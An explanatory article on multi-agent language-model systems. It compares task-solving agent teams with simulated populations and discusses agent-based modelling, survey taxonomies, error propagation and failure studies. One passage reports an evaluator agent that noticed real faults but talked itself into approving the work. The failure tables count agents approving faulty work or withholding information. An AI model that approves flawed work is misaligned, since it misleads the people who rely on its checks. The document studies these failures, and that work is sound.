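# Task-solving and world-simulation multi-agent language-model systems

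## Agents, teams and simulated populations

A multi-agent language-model system is a set of AI agents that run on large language models and exchange messages or act in a shared environment. People build such systems for two main purposes. In a task-solving team, several agents work together to produce something, such as a program or a report. In a simulated population, the agents stand in for people, firms or users so that a researcher can study how they behave. Both can use nearly the same software and the same underlying model, but a team has to produce something that works, while a simulation has to resemble the real population it represents.

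### What an agent is

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. On its own, it takes in a message and returns an answer, as the first chatbots did. An agent, as the programmer Simon Willison defines it, "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In each pass through the loop, the model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step.

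Anthropic's guide *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who asks Anthropic's model Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each receipt photo, picks out the amount and vendor, assigns a category and files the claim in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy, then use what it finds to continue. A fixed script could handle the flagged bill only if its programmer had foreseen the problem.

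In Anthropic's account, an agent has four components. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness holds the instructions and guardrails, such as a rule never to submit an expense claim without confirmation. Tools connect the model to services such as email or an expense system, and the environment determines where the agent runs and which files and websites it can reach. All four affect safety, since an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a carelessly designed harness or an overly permissive tool.

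An agent also needs memory, because a model keeps nothing between calls unless the software supplies it again. The survey *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes short-term memory, held in the text the model is currently reading, from long-term memory, held in an external database the agent can search. An agent, then, is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and the means to act or send messages. This definition is slightly wider than Willison's because it includes agents that have no task to finish and only behave as a person might.

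A system becomes multi-agent when it contains several of these loops, each with its own instructions and memory. The same model often runs all of them. *A Survey on LLM-based Multi-Agent System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines such a system as a collection of agents that can interact and collaborate in a shared environment. The designer of a single agent mostly worries about its inner workings and tools, but the designer of a multi-agent system must also decide who the agents are, which of them talk to each other, and how they reach a joint decision. Ordinary products already work this way. For example, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code can hand parts of a job to "subagents" that run in parallel.

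The definition has borderline cases. In some psychological studies that Guo and colleagues describe, each agent answers the experimenter's questions alone and never interacts with the others. These agents are still a simulated population for most practical purposes, because they represent a set of different people and the results depend on how well they do so.

### A booking program and a new fare

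Suppose a dental practice wants a program that lets patients book appointments online. The practice writes a few sentences about what it needs: patients can see the free slots, no two patients can take the same slot, and anyone can cancel up to a day ahead. Three agents build it. A planner turns the request into a detailed specification, and a programmer writes the code. A tester then tries to book one slot from two browser windows at the same moment, finds that both bookings go through, and reports the fault to the programmer.

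The system takes a request and produces a program. The dental practice and its patients use the program and have no reason to care how the three agents talked to each other to produce it. The result is bad if the program double-books the dentist, loses cancellations or shows one patient's details to another.

Real teams follow this pattern quite closely. Anthropic has described one with a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator that clicks through the running application as a user would. Before each stage of work, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on what will count as finished. In one trial, a lone agent and the team each received a one-sentence request for a tool for making retro video games. The lone agent produced an application that looked right, but the game inside it did not respond to the player's input. The team's version had a playable game with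 some rough edges, but cost more than twenty times as much. This single comparison illustrates the division of labour but does not show how often it is worth the extra cost.

Suppose a city's transport authority is considering higher train fares between seven and nine in the morning and wants to know how many passengers would travel at another time, without experimenting on the whole city. A researcher sets up 500 agents and gives each one a persona, a description of the person it should portray. One persona might be a 41-year-old nurse whose shift starts at half past seven, and another a designer who owns a car and can start work whenever she likes. On each simulated morning, every agent reads the fares, recalls how crowded yesterday's train was, and chooses between taking the usual train, taking an earlier one, driving and staying at home. Ordinary code adds up the choices, calculates the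 crowding and passes it to the agents the next day.

Here the inputs are the personas, the fares and a description of the network. The output is a table of who travelled when, which the authority's planners use to decide on the fare. The target of a simulation is the real population or process that it represents, in this case the city's commuters. A bad result is a table that misleads the planners about them. For example, if 100 of the 500 agents switch to an earlier train, the authority might introduce the fare and cut its peak timetable by a fifth, then find the platforms as full as before because most real passengers cannot choose when their shifts begin. This can happen even if the software runs correctly and every agent gives a sensible reason for its choice.

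*LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025) reports a smaller experiment of this type, in which 40 language-model agents chose between two roads to work on each of 20 days and remembered how long their earlier trips had taken. On the first day, all 40 took the road that was faster when empty. Over time, they settled into a split where both roads took equally long and no agent could gain by switching. Transport engineers call this state a Wardrop equilibrium and widely use it as a standard. The agreement with theory is encouraging, but a comparison with traffic counts on two real roads would be a different and harder test.

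The agents in both examples are given something like a character, which Guo and colleagues call a "profile". The tester's instructions may well begin by telling it that it is an experienced software tester, but nobody checks whether it resembles real testers as long as it finds the faults. The purpose of the simulated nurse, however, is to resemble a real one.

### Agent-based modelling, before and after language models

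Simulated populations are much older than language models. Since the early 1970s, researchers have used agent-based modelling, which describes a system from the viewpoint of its individual members. Bonabeau (2002), in *Agent-Based Modeling*, describes a method in which each simulated individual assesses its situation and makes decisions according to a set of rules. The researcher runs the model to see the combined effect of these decisions. The word "agent" here does not imply AI, since an agent's rule can be a single line.

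The best-known case, described in Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), was run without a computer. Schelling placed 138 pieces of two kinds at random on a board of 208 squares. Each piece stood for a person, and the eight squares around it were its neighbourhood. Everyone wanted at least half of their neighbours to be of their own kind, and anyone who was discontented moved to the nearest empty square that met this demand. At the start, 43 pieces were discontented, and the average share of like neighbours was 53% for one kind and 46% for the other. Each move could make others discontented, so Schelling kept moving pieces until everyone was satisfied. By then the board was sharply divided, with shares of about five-sixths and four-fifths, even though everyone would have accepted an even mixture.

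Modellers call this emergence, because the system as a whole shows a pattern that nobody wrote into its parts. Schelling warned for the same reason against inferring people's motives from the pattern they produce together.

Later models were far larger. Bonabeau describes TRANSIMS, a traffic simulation from the Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which built synthetic travellers from census and survey data and followed their journeys second by second. When a trip took too long, a traveller could change route, leave at another time or switch from car to bus. The team generated morning plans for some 3.5 million travellers in the area around Dallas and Fort Worth. They used the plans that included travel in a 25-square-mile district to compare two road schemes, widening the freeway and improving local roads. Both reduced congestion, but improving local roads unexpectedly did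 more to make journey times predictable from day to day. TRANSIMS was used to answer the same sort of question as the invented commuter study, without a language model.

The main advantage of a hand-written rule is that anyone can read it. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Schelling's rule as it appears in Mesa, a common programming library for agent-based models. In about a dozen lines, the code counts an agent's neighbours of its own type, divides by its total number of neighbours, and moves the agent if the result is below a threshold. To study a slightly more tolerant population, a researcher lowers the threshold and runs the model again, knowing exactly what differs between the two runs.

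*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) traces two long-standing criticisms of agent-based models. The first is that a handful of "if-then" rules leaves out beliefs, memories, emotions and social norms. The second is that modellers often chose rules that seemed sensible to them, with little supporting data, and that a model with many adjustable parts can fit almost any data. Critics also objected that Schelling's board made segregation look like the natural product of private preferences and left out structural racism and discriminatory lending. Schelling had set organised and economic segregation aside at the outset, adding that they might well matter more. From about 2010, agent-based modelling lost ground to the direct analysis of digital data.

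Language models revived it by addressing the first complaint. To model the commuters the older way, a researcher would have to write a rule such as "if the peak fare exceeds 3% of the day's wage and working hours are flexible, take the earlier train". With a language model, the researcher writes a persona and asks what this person does, and the model answers using patterns learned from human writing. The agent can then respond to events no one wrote a rule for, such as a rumour of a strike. Language-model agents can also exchange arguments. In older models of how opinions spread, as *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) points out, influence mostly meant that one agent's number moved towards or away from another's.

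Using a language model to drive the agents means giving up the readable rule. Larooij and Törnberg stress that nobody can say with any confidence why a network with billions of parameters gave one answer and not another, and that the same input can produce different answers on different runs. If 100 simulated commuters change trains, the researcher can read the reasons the agents gave but has no threshold to inspect. Larooij and Törnberg also expect language models to worsen the second complaint, about the missing connection to data.

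Blando and colleagues tested the effects of replacing a rule with a language model in the simplest setting they could find. They changed one agent in Schelling's model so that it received verbal descriptions of its neighbours and used a language model to sort them into similar and different. Some of the smaller models, which can run on a laptop, sorted neighbours incorrectly or called the wrong tool. The larger models they tried passed the checks. The simulation then behaved as it had before but ran much more slowly. Because the language model only did the rule's job, the experiment could not show any gain in realism, but it did show that such a replacement can introduce errors the rule could never make.

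Many designers therefore mix the two. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) presents a simulation in which language models make only strategic choices, such as where to invest, and written rules govern the market and the scoring. In the commuter example, likewise, the agents choose their trains, and the simulation calculates how full each train is with plain arithmetic.

### Output correctness and validity

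A team's result has output correctness if it meets the requirements of the task. Someone can largely check the booking program by listing the requirements, trying to book one slot twice or cancel an appointment 23 hours ahead, and seeing what happens. The tests may miss a fault, and the requirements may be badly chosen (perhaps the practice forgot that some treatments take two slots). Taste is harder to test than function, though Anthropic made some progress by having an evaluator grade designs against written criteria instead of asking whether they were beautiful. In all these cases, both the result and the standard for judging it are available.

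A simulation is valid if it supports the claim someone makes from it about its target. Testing inside the computer alone cannot establish this. Modellers have long distinguished verification from validation. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* describes verification as asking whether one is "building the model right" and validation as asking whether one is "building the right model". The researcher can verify the commuter simulation by confirming that every agent sees the correct fare and that the daily choices add up to 500. To validate it, she needs data from the city, such as ticket-gate records from before and after an earlier fare rise. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction between their two groups of systems, assessing teams mainly by performance on specific tasks and simulations by consistency with the real situation.

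A simulation's validity depends on the claim it is used to support and the purpose of that claim. Larooij and Törnberg adopt the simulation researcher Robert Sargent's standard that a model's output must be accurate enough for its intended use, across the range of conditions it is meant for. The 500 commuters might be good evidence that people with flexible hours will move first, but much weaker evidence that a fifth of all passengers will move. Their responses might also be accurate enough for a rise of 10% but not for a doubling.

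Bonabeau gives an older example of a simulation supported by outside evidence. Two hundred simulated people try to leave a burning hall through one exit. After 45 seconds, 44 have escaped and five are injured. With a column just in front of the exit, slightly to one side, 72 escape and nobody is injured. The simulation alone would convince few people, but real-world experiments also found that the column helps. The transport authority has weaker evidence because nobody in its city has yet paid the new fare. It can test its simulation against past fare changes, but even a good match wouldn't show whether the simulation predicted the passengers' response or the model repeated it from its training data.

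## How surveys separate task solving from world simulation

The division into task-solving teams and simulated populations follows a 2024 survey by Guo and colleagues, which sorted the field's applications into problem solving and world simulation. Some later surveys keep this division, while others rename it or drop it. They differ most in how they classify a handful of systems, especially those that play games or trade shares.

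### The two groups in Guo and colleagues' survey

Problem solving covers software development, robotics, science experiments and debate. In the robotics system RoCo, each robot arm has its own language model. The models exchange messages to settle on a plan, and conventional software works out the movements and checks for collisions. In a chemistry project, separate agents plan, search the literature, write code and direct robots to improve the synthesis of complex materials. Human experts remain central because experiments are expensive and language models make things up. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, criticise one another's reasoning over a few rounds and settle on one answer.

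World simulation covers society, games, psychology, the economy, recommender systems (software that suggests films or products), policy making and disease. Researchers have simulated a town of 25 residents, a social network of 17,945 agents concerned with nuclear energy, an island community facing a water pollution crisis, and a population that isolates itself when infections rise. According to Guo and colleagues, language models are useful for task solving because agents can have specialised expertise, and for world simulation because the models can play roles.

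Their main table has 11 rows for problem solving and 20 for world simulation, and records the same features for both.

| Feature | Problem solving | World simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A code interpreter or a robot's surroundings; none for the debates | A virtual setting such as a town or a game, or none; "Physical" in one row |
| Profiles | Designers write them, sometimes with a model's help | The same methods, plus existing datasets in three rows |
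| Communication | Cooperation or debate; layered, centralised or decentralised | Also competition; decentralised wherever the table gives a structure |
| Feedback | From the environment, other agents and, in three rows, humans | From the environment and other agents |

Task-solving and world-simulation systems both use virtual environments, or "sandboxes", but for different purposes. A team of agents developing software runs its program in a code interpreter to check whether it works. In a world simulation, the streets and rules of a town are part of what the researcher is modelling, so they have to suit the research question.

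Because simulated people have to resemble real ones, some of their profiles come from datasets, such as a record of real film ratings.

Software teams pass work down through layers, as in a company. Agents in the simulations communicate directly, without a chain of command. Competition appears only in the simulation rows, where it is part of the subject being simulated, such as countries at war or restaurants competing for customers.

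Feedback shows the difference between the two kinds of system most clearly. Guo and colleagues define feedback as information about the outcome of an action, which agents can use to improve. A programmer agent, for example, gets an error message and corrects its code. They write that some simulated agents get no feedback because the researcher only wants to analyse the results, as when studying how an emotion spreads through a social network. The researcher can simply count how many agents the emotion reaches.

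Yet no row of the table has "None" under feedback. The row on emotion propagation lists other agents as the source. The mismatch probably comes from two meanings of "feedback". An agent in a social network constantly receives replies, but these don't push it to perform better. The simulated commuters likewise learn how crowded yesterday's train was, as real commuters do. Rewarding them for finding the shortest journey might make them better commuters but less representative of the city's passengers.

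### Rows that do not fit

The table's first column is headed "Motivation", so a system's purpose should decide its group, and for most rows it does. The clearest exception is TradingGPT, a set of trader agents with layered memories and distinct characters that debate with each other. Its developers wanted to improve trading performance, but Guo and colleagues list it under world simulation, beside a macroeconomic model and a virtual town of competing restaurants.

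They also give TradingGPT the environment label "Physical", which no other simulation in the table has. They define the label as covering real surroundings in which actions have physical results, such as a floor that a robot sweeps. Shares are not physical objects, so the label presumably refers to a real market, or at least to real market data. That makes it even stranger to class TradingGPT as a simulation, because its success depends on whether it makes money, however closely its agents resemble human traders.

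Games are a more common source of difficulty for this classification. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a pack that kills someone each night, and by day everyone argues about whom to vote out. The survey places Werewolf and similar games under simulation because they mimic human interaction and let researchers test ideas from game theory. That reason fits some of the work, but other projects aim to make agents play well. One uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to produce Werewolf agents with better strategies, and another helps agents see through deception in the game Avalon. Guo and colleagues list the cooking game Overcooked as a simulation benchmark, while Chen and colleagues list it as a task-solving benchmark.

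Agent4Rec, which uses 1,000 simulated film viewers to test recommender systems, is a borderline case for another reason. Like the agents in some of the psychological studies, its agents never talk to each other. Its purpose is plainly simulation, because it is useful only if the agents choose films as real viewers do.

The table's second column, which gives the research domain, probably caused the misfiling. Finance belongs to economics, and most of the economics projects are simulations, so a trading tool is listed with them. Domain is only a rough guide to purpose, because people can use agents either to study a market or to make money in it.

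The survey's remarks on benchmarks offer a better clue. Problem-solving benchmarks mostly test how well agents plan and reason together, while simulation benchmarks either measure how closely the simulated world matches the real one or "analyze the behaviors of different agents". The last phrase fits many of the game projects, and analyzing behavior doesn't require a real-world counterpart.

### A third purpose and three levels

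In December 2024, Chen and colleagues surveyed 125 papers and made evaluating agents a separate category, alongside solving tasks and simulating scenarios. To evaluate agents, a researcher might place them in an auction or a game and observe how well they plan, lead or compete. Unlike a fixed list of questions, such a test changes as the agents act, and its answers are less likely to leak into training data. The category also includes training, because the rewards that measure an agent's performance can be used to improve the agent.

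Some systems still appear more than once. One Werewolf project is an example of task performance, measured by win rate, and appears again under evaluation and training. Another Werewolf project is an example of simulation. The town of 25 residents is also a simulation, but it appears in the discussion of how to score task solving because people ranked the quality of its agents' behaviour. Some overlap is unavoidable when a survey sorts whole systems and people use the same system for several purposes.

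*From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) takes nearly the opposite approach and treats all of this work as simulation, at three levels. An individual simulation imitates a particular person or demographic group, without interaction between agents. A scenario simulation brings a small number of agents together around a goal. A society simulation follows a larger and more varied population to see what emerges. As the population grows, researchers usually have to describe each individual in less detail.

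Under this scheme, the software teams ChatDev and MetaGPT are scenario simulations because their agents play the staff of a software company. TradingGPT is also grouped with them as a "task-driven" scenario, which suits it better than being grouped with macroeconomic models. But "simulation" is misleading here, because people use MetaGPT to produce a program, not to study how software companies behave.

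The levels also overlap. The survey study by Argyle and colleagues, in which a language model answers as members of the American public, appears under both individual and society simulation. Each agent imitates one kind of person, but the researchers want to know how answers are distributed across the whole group.

The older division between task solving and world simulation reappears in how Mou and colleagues approach evaluation. They judge scenario simulations by how well the agents solve the task, and society simulations mainly by comparison with real-world data. A society simulation, they write, "does not aim to solve a task or problem". They class both as simulation, but the line they draw between them still separates much the same kinds of work as the older division.

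### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Several later works keep two groups but classify games differently. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the groups decision-making and behaviour simulation. *Fetch.ai* (Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues, 2025) keeps the headings of problem solving and world simulation within a broader overview. Both put games under simulation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) separates social simulation from task collaboration but counts text-based games as tasks.

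Other surveys classify systems by how they work. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) classifies them by who controls the agents, how the agents interact and whether they are all the same kind. It treats role-playing and social simulation as a single style of interaction, giving product manager and engineer as example roles. This is reasonable for an engineer choosing an architecture, but it puts a team of agents that writes software in the same category as a simulated town.

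*A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), which covers the operation of agent systems, first separates single agents from groups, then includes role-playing and simulation as one type of group. Its table of success rates shows a problem with not classifying systems by purpose. The same column lists 59.1% for WebVoyager, an agent that browses the web, and 45.89% for the Second World War in WarAgent, a simulation of historical conflicts. A browsing agent succeeds when it completes its task, while a simulated war presumably succeeds when it resembles the recorded one, so the two percentages are not comparable.

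*Beyond Static Responses* (2025) offers social scientists a different scheme, which arranges systems along a continuum of agency. The continuum runs from level 0, where a language model is a tool that produces one response at a time, to level 4, where several agents divide up work, negotiate and share goals. The scale can help a researcher decide how elaborate a system to build, but it does not separate task solving from world simulation, since a level 4 system might be writing software or imitating a parliament.

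*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), sorts systems by how much control the researcher has. At one end, researchers give every agent a role, an objective and rules for interaction, and judge the system against the goals they designed it for. At the other end, they place agents in an open environment and watch which groups and conventions emerge, work the textbook describes as "closer to ethnography than to benchmarking".

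Van Duijn and colleagues stress that the difference between task solving and world simulation is one of degree. Their borderline case is AgentVerse, a problem-solving team that repeatedly recruits experts, makes decisions, acts on them and evaluates the result. Although nobody had designed them to, its agents also volunteered to help each other, conformed when others criticised them, and occasionally behaved destructively. A survey that sorts systems only by purpose can easily overlook such behaviour in a problem-solving team.

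However, control and purpose can vary independently. The tightly controlled commuter study belongs near the role-based end with ChatDev, even though the study represents real passengers and ChatDev produces software.

### Claims about people and claims about AI

A figure in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations with language models, groups research under four objectives, arranged in two rows.

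- **Upper left:** Language models stand in for humans, and the researcher tests whether some factor brings about a behaviour. The commuter study belongs here, with the higher fare as the factor. Its conclusion is about people.
- **Upper right:** The researcher tests whether a human social behaviour arises spontaneously in language models. An example would be whether agents drift towards the majority opinion when nothing in their instructions suggests it. The behaviour is a property of the AI.
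- **Lower left:** The researcher uses prompts to make an AI society behave in a chosen way, as a game designer might want villagers who gossip. It does not matter whether they would have gossiped without the prompt.
- **Lower right:** The researcher describes how an AI society behaves, whether or not the behaviour resembles anything human.

The upper-right quadrant is the least clearly defined of the four. *The PIMMUR Principles* describes the behaviour there as a property of the AI itself, but the figure's caption describes the whole upper row as concerned with claims about human society. Both descriptions make sense. Researchers need to observe only the agents to report that agents follow the majority, but they also need evidence about people to report that agents follow it as people do.

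The figure leaves out teams that write software or run experiments, but it usefully splits the simulation group, making room for research on agents' behavior that involves no claims about humans. An AI collective is a group of interacting agents that researchers study as AI systems in their own right, not as stand-ins for people. A Werewolf match between language models can be a simulated population in one study and an AI collective in another, even when both use the same software.

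### What would count as the system being wrong

Purpose is still the best basis for the division, but "motivation" is too vague to settle the hard cases. It helps to ask what would count as an error. For a task-solving team, it is incorrect output. For a simulated population, it is an invalid simulation, which can result from agents performing too well. For an AI collective, it is attributing to the agents a behaviour that came only from a quirk of the experiment.

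By this test, TradingGPT is a task-solving team, because poor trading results would count against it. An economist could use the same agents to study how human traders react to bad news. In that study, calm, profitable trading during a crash would be a fault if real traders panic.

Werewolf can fall into any of the three groups, depending on its purpose. An agent trained to win fails when it plays badly. If a psychologist uses the game to study how people detect liars, the agents fail when they catch liars whom people would miss. A laboratory studying how readily its own model deceives others would not need a comparison with people, but it should distrust a result that disappears when someone rewords the rules.

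The test applies to a particular claim, so a single system may have to pass more than one version of it. If the town of 25 residents is used to fill a video game with convincing characters, the players' approval is one of the requirements. Someone who cites the town as evidence of how news spreads in real communities needs evidence from real communities as well. Systems that train agents in a simulation for use in the real world also face both kinds of test.

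Forecasting is the hardest case to classify. Mou and colleagues include a system that simulates US Supreme Court decisions among their task-driven scenarios, and cite it as an example of evaluation by accuracy. If its task is to predict the court's rulings, a wrong prediction is both a failed task and a faulty simulation, so output correctness and validity coincide. They differ again if someone also claims that the simulated justices reach their rulings for the same reasons as the real ones, since a correct prediction could rest on different reasoning.

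## How an agent team produces a result and where errors enter

A task-solving team fails when its output is incorrect, and the mistake can enter anywhere between the request and the finished program. The dental practice's booking program is small enough to trace from start to finish. The most important line of the request here is that anyone can cancel up to a day ahead.

### A software company made of agents

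Two designs from 2023, MetaGPT and ChatDev, set the pattern for agent teams that write software. Both are organised like a software company and start from a short request in plain language.

In MetaGPT, five agents work in a fixed order. A product manager turns the request into a requirements document. An architect decides which files the program needs and how they fit together, a project manager splits the design into tasks, an engineer writes the code, and a quality-assurance engineer tests it. The agents mostly exchange documents in set formats instead of chatting. Each posts its document to a shared pool, and the others take what is relevant to their roles.

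Suppose the product manager writes that patients may cancel until the end of the previous day, but the practice wanted at least 24 hours' notice. The architect designs a check that compares only dates, the engineer codes it, and the tester confirms that a patient with a Tuesday appointment can cancel on Monday but not on Tuesday. Everyone after the product manager has done the job properly, but a patient due at 4 p.m. on Tuesday can still cancel at 5 p.m. on Monday, only 23 hours ahead.

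ChatDev divides the work into phases such as design, coding and testing, and each phase into short conversations between two agents. One gives instructions and the other carries them out. A programmer might talk first to a reviewer, who reads the code, and then to a tester, who runs it and passes on the error messages. To avoid code that looks complete but relies on functions nobody has written, ChatDev has the agent receiving an instruction ask for missing details before answering.

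Running the code exposes faults that a reader can easily miss. MetaGPT's engineer agent ran its program, read any error message and tried again, up to three times. In ChatDev, a conversation about code ended after two successive rounds without a change to the code, or after ten rounds in total. Such rules ensure that the team stops, but the program may be unfinished. The code may also stay unchanged because neither agent has noticed a fault in it.

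### Teams in 2026

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a team of agents with no product manager or coordinator. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project. To claim a task, it put a text file in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. After finishing, the agent merged its changes with everyone else's, and a new session began on the next task, relying on progress notes that earlier sessions had left in the project.

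The team produced a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. It can compile a working version of the Linux operating system's core. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner also concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates the implementation.

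Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He found that the check on the agents' work had to be nearly perfect, or they would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up an automatic check to block changes that broke existing code. Compiling the Linux kernel was one enormous task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then compiled most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault involved the selected files, so the agents could work separately again on different bugs.

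The planner, generator and evaluator in Anthropic's other team are more like the staff roles in 2023 systems, but they hand over work differently. The planner deliberately leaves out technical detail, because a mistake in the specification could carry through to the code. Written agreements between the generator and the evaluator supply that detail. For the retro game tool, the agreement for the third stage alone had 27 criteria. At first, the evaluator found real faults but then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. The engineer in charge had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgments were reasonable.

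When a stronger model came out, the engineer removed the division into stages and moved the evaluator to the end. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense on tasks that the new model handled reliably alone, but it still helped with harder parts of the work. MetaGPT and ChatDev build the team around roles, whereas these engineers concentrated on the checks and dropped structure that the model no longer needed.

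### The arithmetic of chained steps

In MetaGPT's order, the booking request changes hands six times. It goes from the practice to the product manager, the architect, the project manager, the engineer and the tester, and the finished program then goes back to the practice. Suppose each hand-over is correct 95% of the time and any uncorrected error spoils the program. The chance of a correct program is then 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so more than a quarter of programs would be wrong even though each agent looks reliable.

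If a reviewer checks each hand-over and catches 80% of the errors, and the team corrects all of those, the error rate at each hand-over falls from 5% to 1%. The chance of a correct program then rises to 0.99⁶, or about 94%. But a reviewer running on the same model may read "up to a day ahead" exactly as the product manager did. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the errors because it shares such misreadings, the error rate falls only to 4%, and the chance of a correct program is 0.96⁶, or about 78%.

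In general, with *n* hand-overs, an error rate *e* at each and a share *c* of errors caught, the chance of a correct result is

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

The formula assumes that an error at one hand-over doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Real errors probably cluster, since a vague request makes errors more likely at every stage. If all the errors fell on the same 5% of requests, 95% of the programs would be correct even without a reviewer, while if no two errors fell on the same request, only 70% would be. The 74% is therefore close to the worst case for a chain with this error rate.

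Clustering does harm when reviewers miss the same errors. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96%, and about 99% of programs would be correct. If the second reviewer misses exactly the errors that the first one misses, still only 94% of programs would be correct. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and bad repairs, and bad repairs are common in practice. Fixes to Carlini's compiler frequently broke something else when the work neared the limit of what the model could do.

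The error rate can also rise as the work goes on. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on the failures of language-model agents and found that failure increases more than proportionally with task length. In long software conversations, agents reread files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had already failed. An agent that gets 95% of short steps right may do worse on the same steps late in a long job.

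### How a false statement spreads

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, an error called hallucination. In a team, the next agent may take such a statement as fact. A common cause is a gap in the instructions. According to research reviewed by Albayaydh and colleagues, when a request leaves out something models need, they tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it. If the architect of the booking program assumes that every appointment lasts half an hour, the engineer sees "30 minutes" in a finished design document, with no sign that it was a guess.

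*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case of this kind from a forecasting experiment. Several agents worked on a question in sequence, and the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. The chain still produced a confident probability. In another case, the agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. These are single cases, so they show how an error can spread but not how often it does.

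Errors can also spread between finished pieces of work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). It also revised 14 others that day.

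Checking each part separately can miss such trouble, because accidents can arise from the way components interact even when each one works as designed (*The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026). If the dental practice is in Britain, for example, the calendar might store times in UTC and the reminder service might treat them as local time. Both could pass their own tests, but in summer, when British time is an hour ahead of UTC, the reminders would tell patients to come an hour early.

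### Fourteen ways to fail

In the best-known study of failures in agent teams, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 traces, or records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven software frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. They closely analysed 150 of the traces with human experts to develop MAST, a list of 14 failure modes in three groups. The experts agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then used a language model to label the full set.

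| Group | Share of failures | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps already done (15.7%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Drifting away from the task (7.4%), going ahead without asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Approving faulty work (9.1%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages are shares of all the failures the model labelled, not of failed runs, and one run can contain several failures. Few of the failures involved an agent withholding information (0.8%) or ignoring another agent's input (1.9%).

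The boundaries between the groups are debatable. An agent that disobeys a clear specification counts as a system design error, although a better model might have obeyed. Weak verification is easier to recognise. For example, ChatDev produced a chess program that passed a superficial check, such as whether the code compiled, but nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

The teams in the study ran on models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which are far behind those of late 2026. The percentages are therefore not a reliable estimate of how teams fail now, but later researchers have kept using the categories.

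*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running on three newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. The failure that best separated them was incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because an agent can approve a wrong result only if there is one. But successful runs often contained mistaken approvals too, so a mistaken approval does not always ruin the final result.

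MAST's original teams shared a workspace and a coordinating program. Agents that belong to different people, each with private information, fail in partly different ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026) found no counterpart among such agents for three MAST modes, including step repetition, the most common mode in the table. Those three modes require a shared process. Such agents can also fail in a way that has no equivalent in MAST, when one never discovers that someone else's agent has the ability it needs.

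### Discussion that does not correct the mistake

Also in October 2026, Pitre, Hou and colleagues looked more closely at what goes wrong when agents talk, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Groups of agents debated 7,300 tasks in fields such as medicine, finance and programming. They gave wrong answers to 3,543 of them, and 3,211 of those debates had lasted more than one round. A language model did most of the sorting of these failures into types. As a check, human annotators who had not seen the list of types described what had gone wrong in 200 of the debates, and 93.4% of the errors they noticed fitted one of the list's detailed labels.

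The most common problem was a failure to recover from errors. In 94.9% of the failed debates, the agents missed or mishandled a chance to correct one, for instance by ignoring a correction or new evidence. This figure means little on its own, since a group that fully recovered from its mistakes would not have reached a wrong answer, so a comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. An annotation procedure that hid the final outcome found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But the agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of the failed debates and only 20% of the successful ones.

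Much of the damage happened in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. Reasoning errors became less common, but errors in reaching agreement became more common, and further discussion often reinforced a wrong answer. This may be partly because language models tend to agree with one another.

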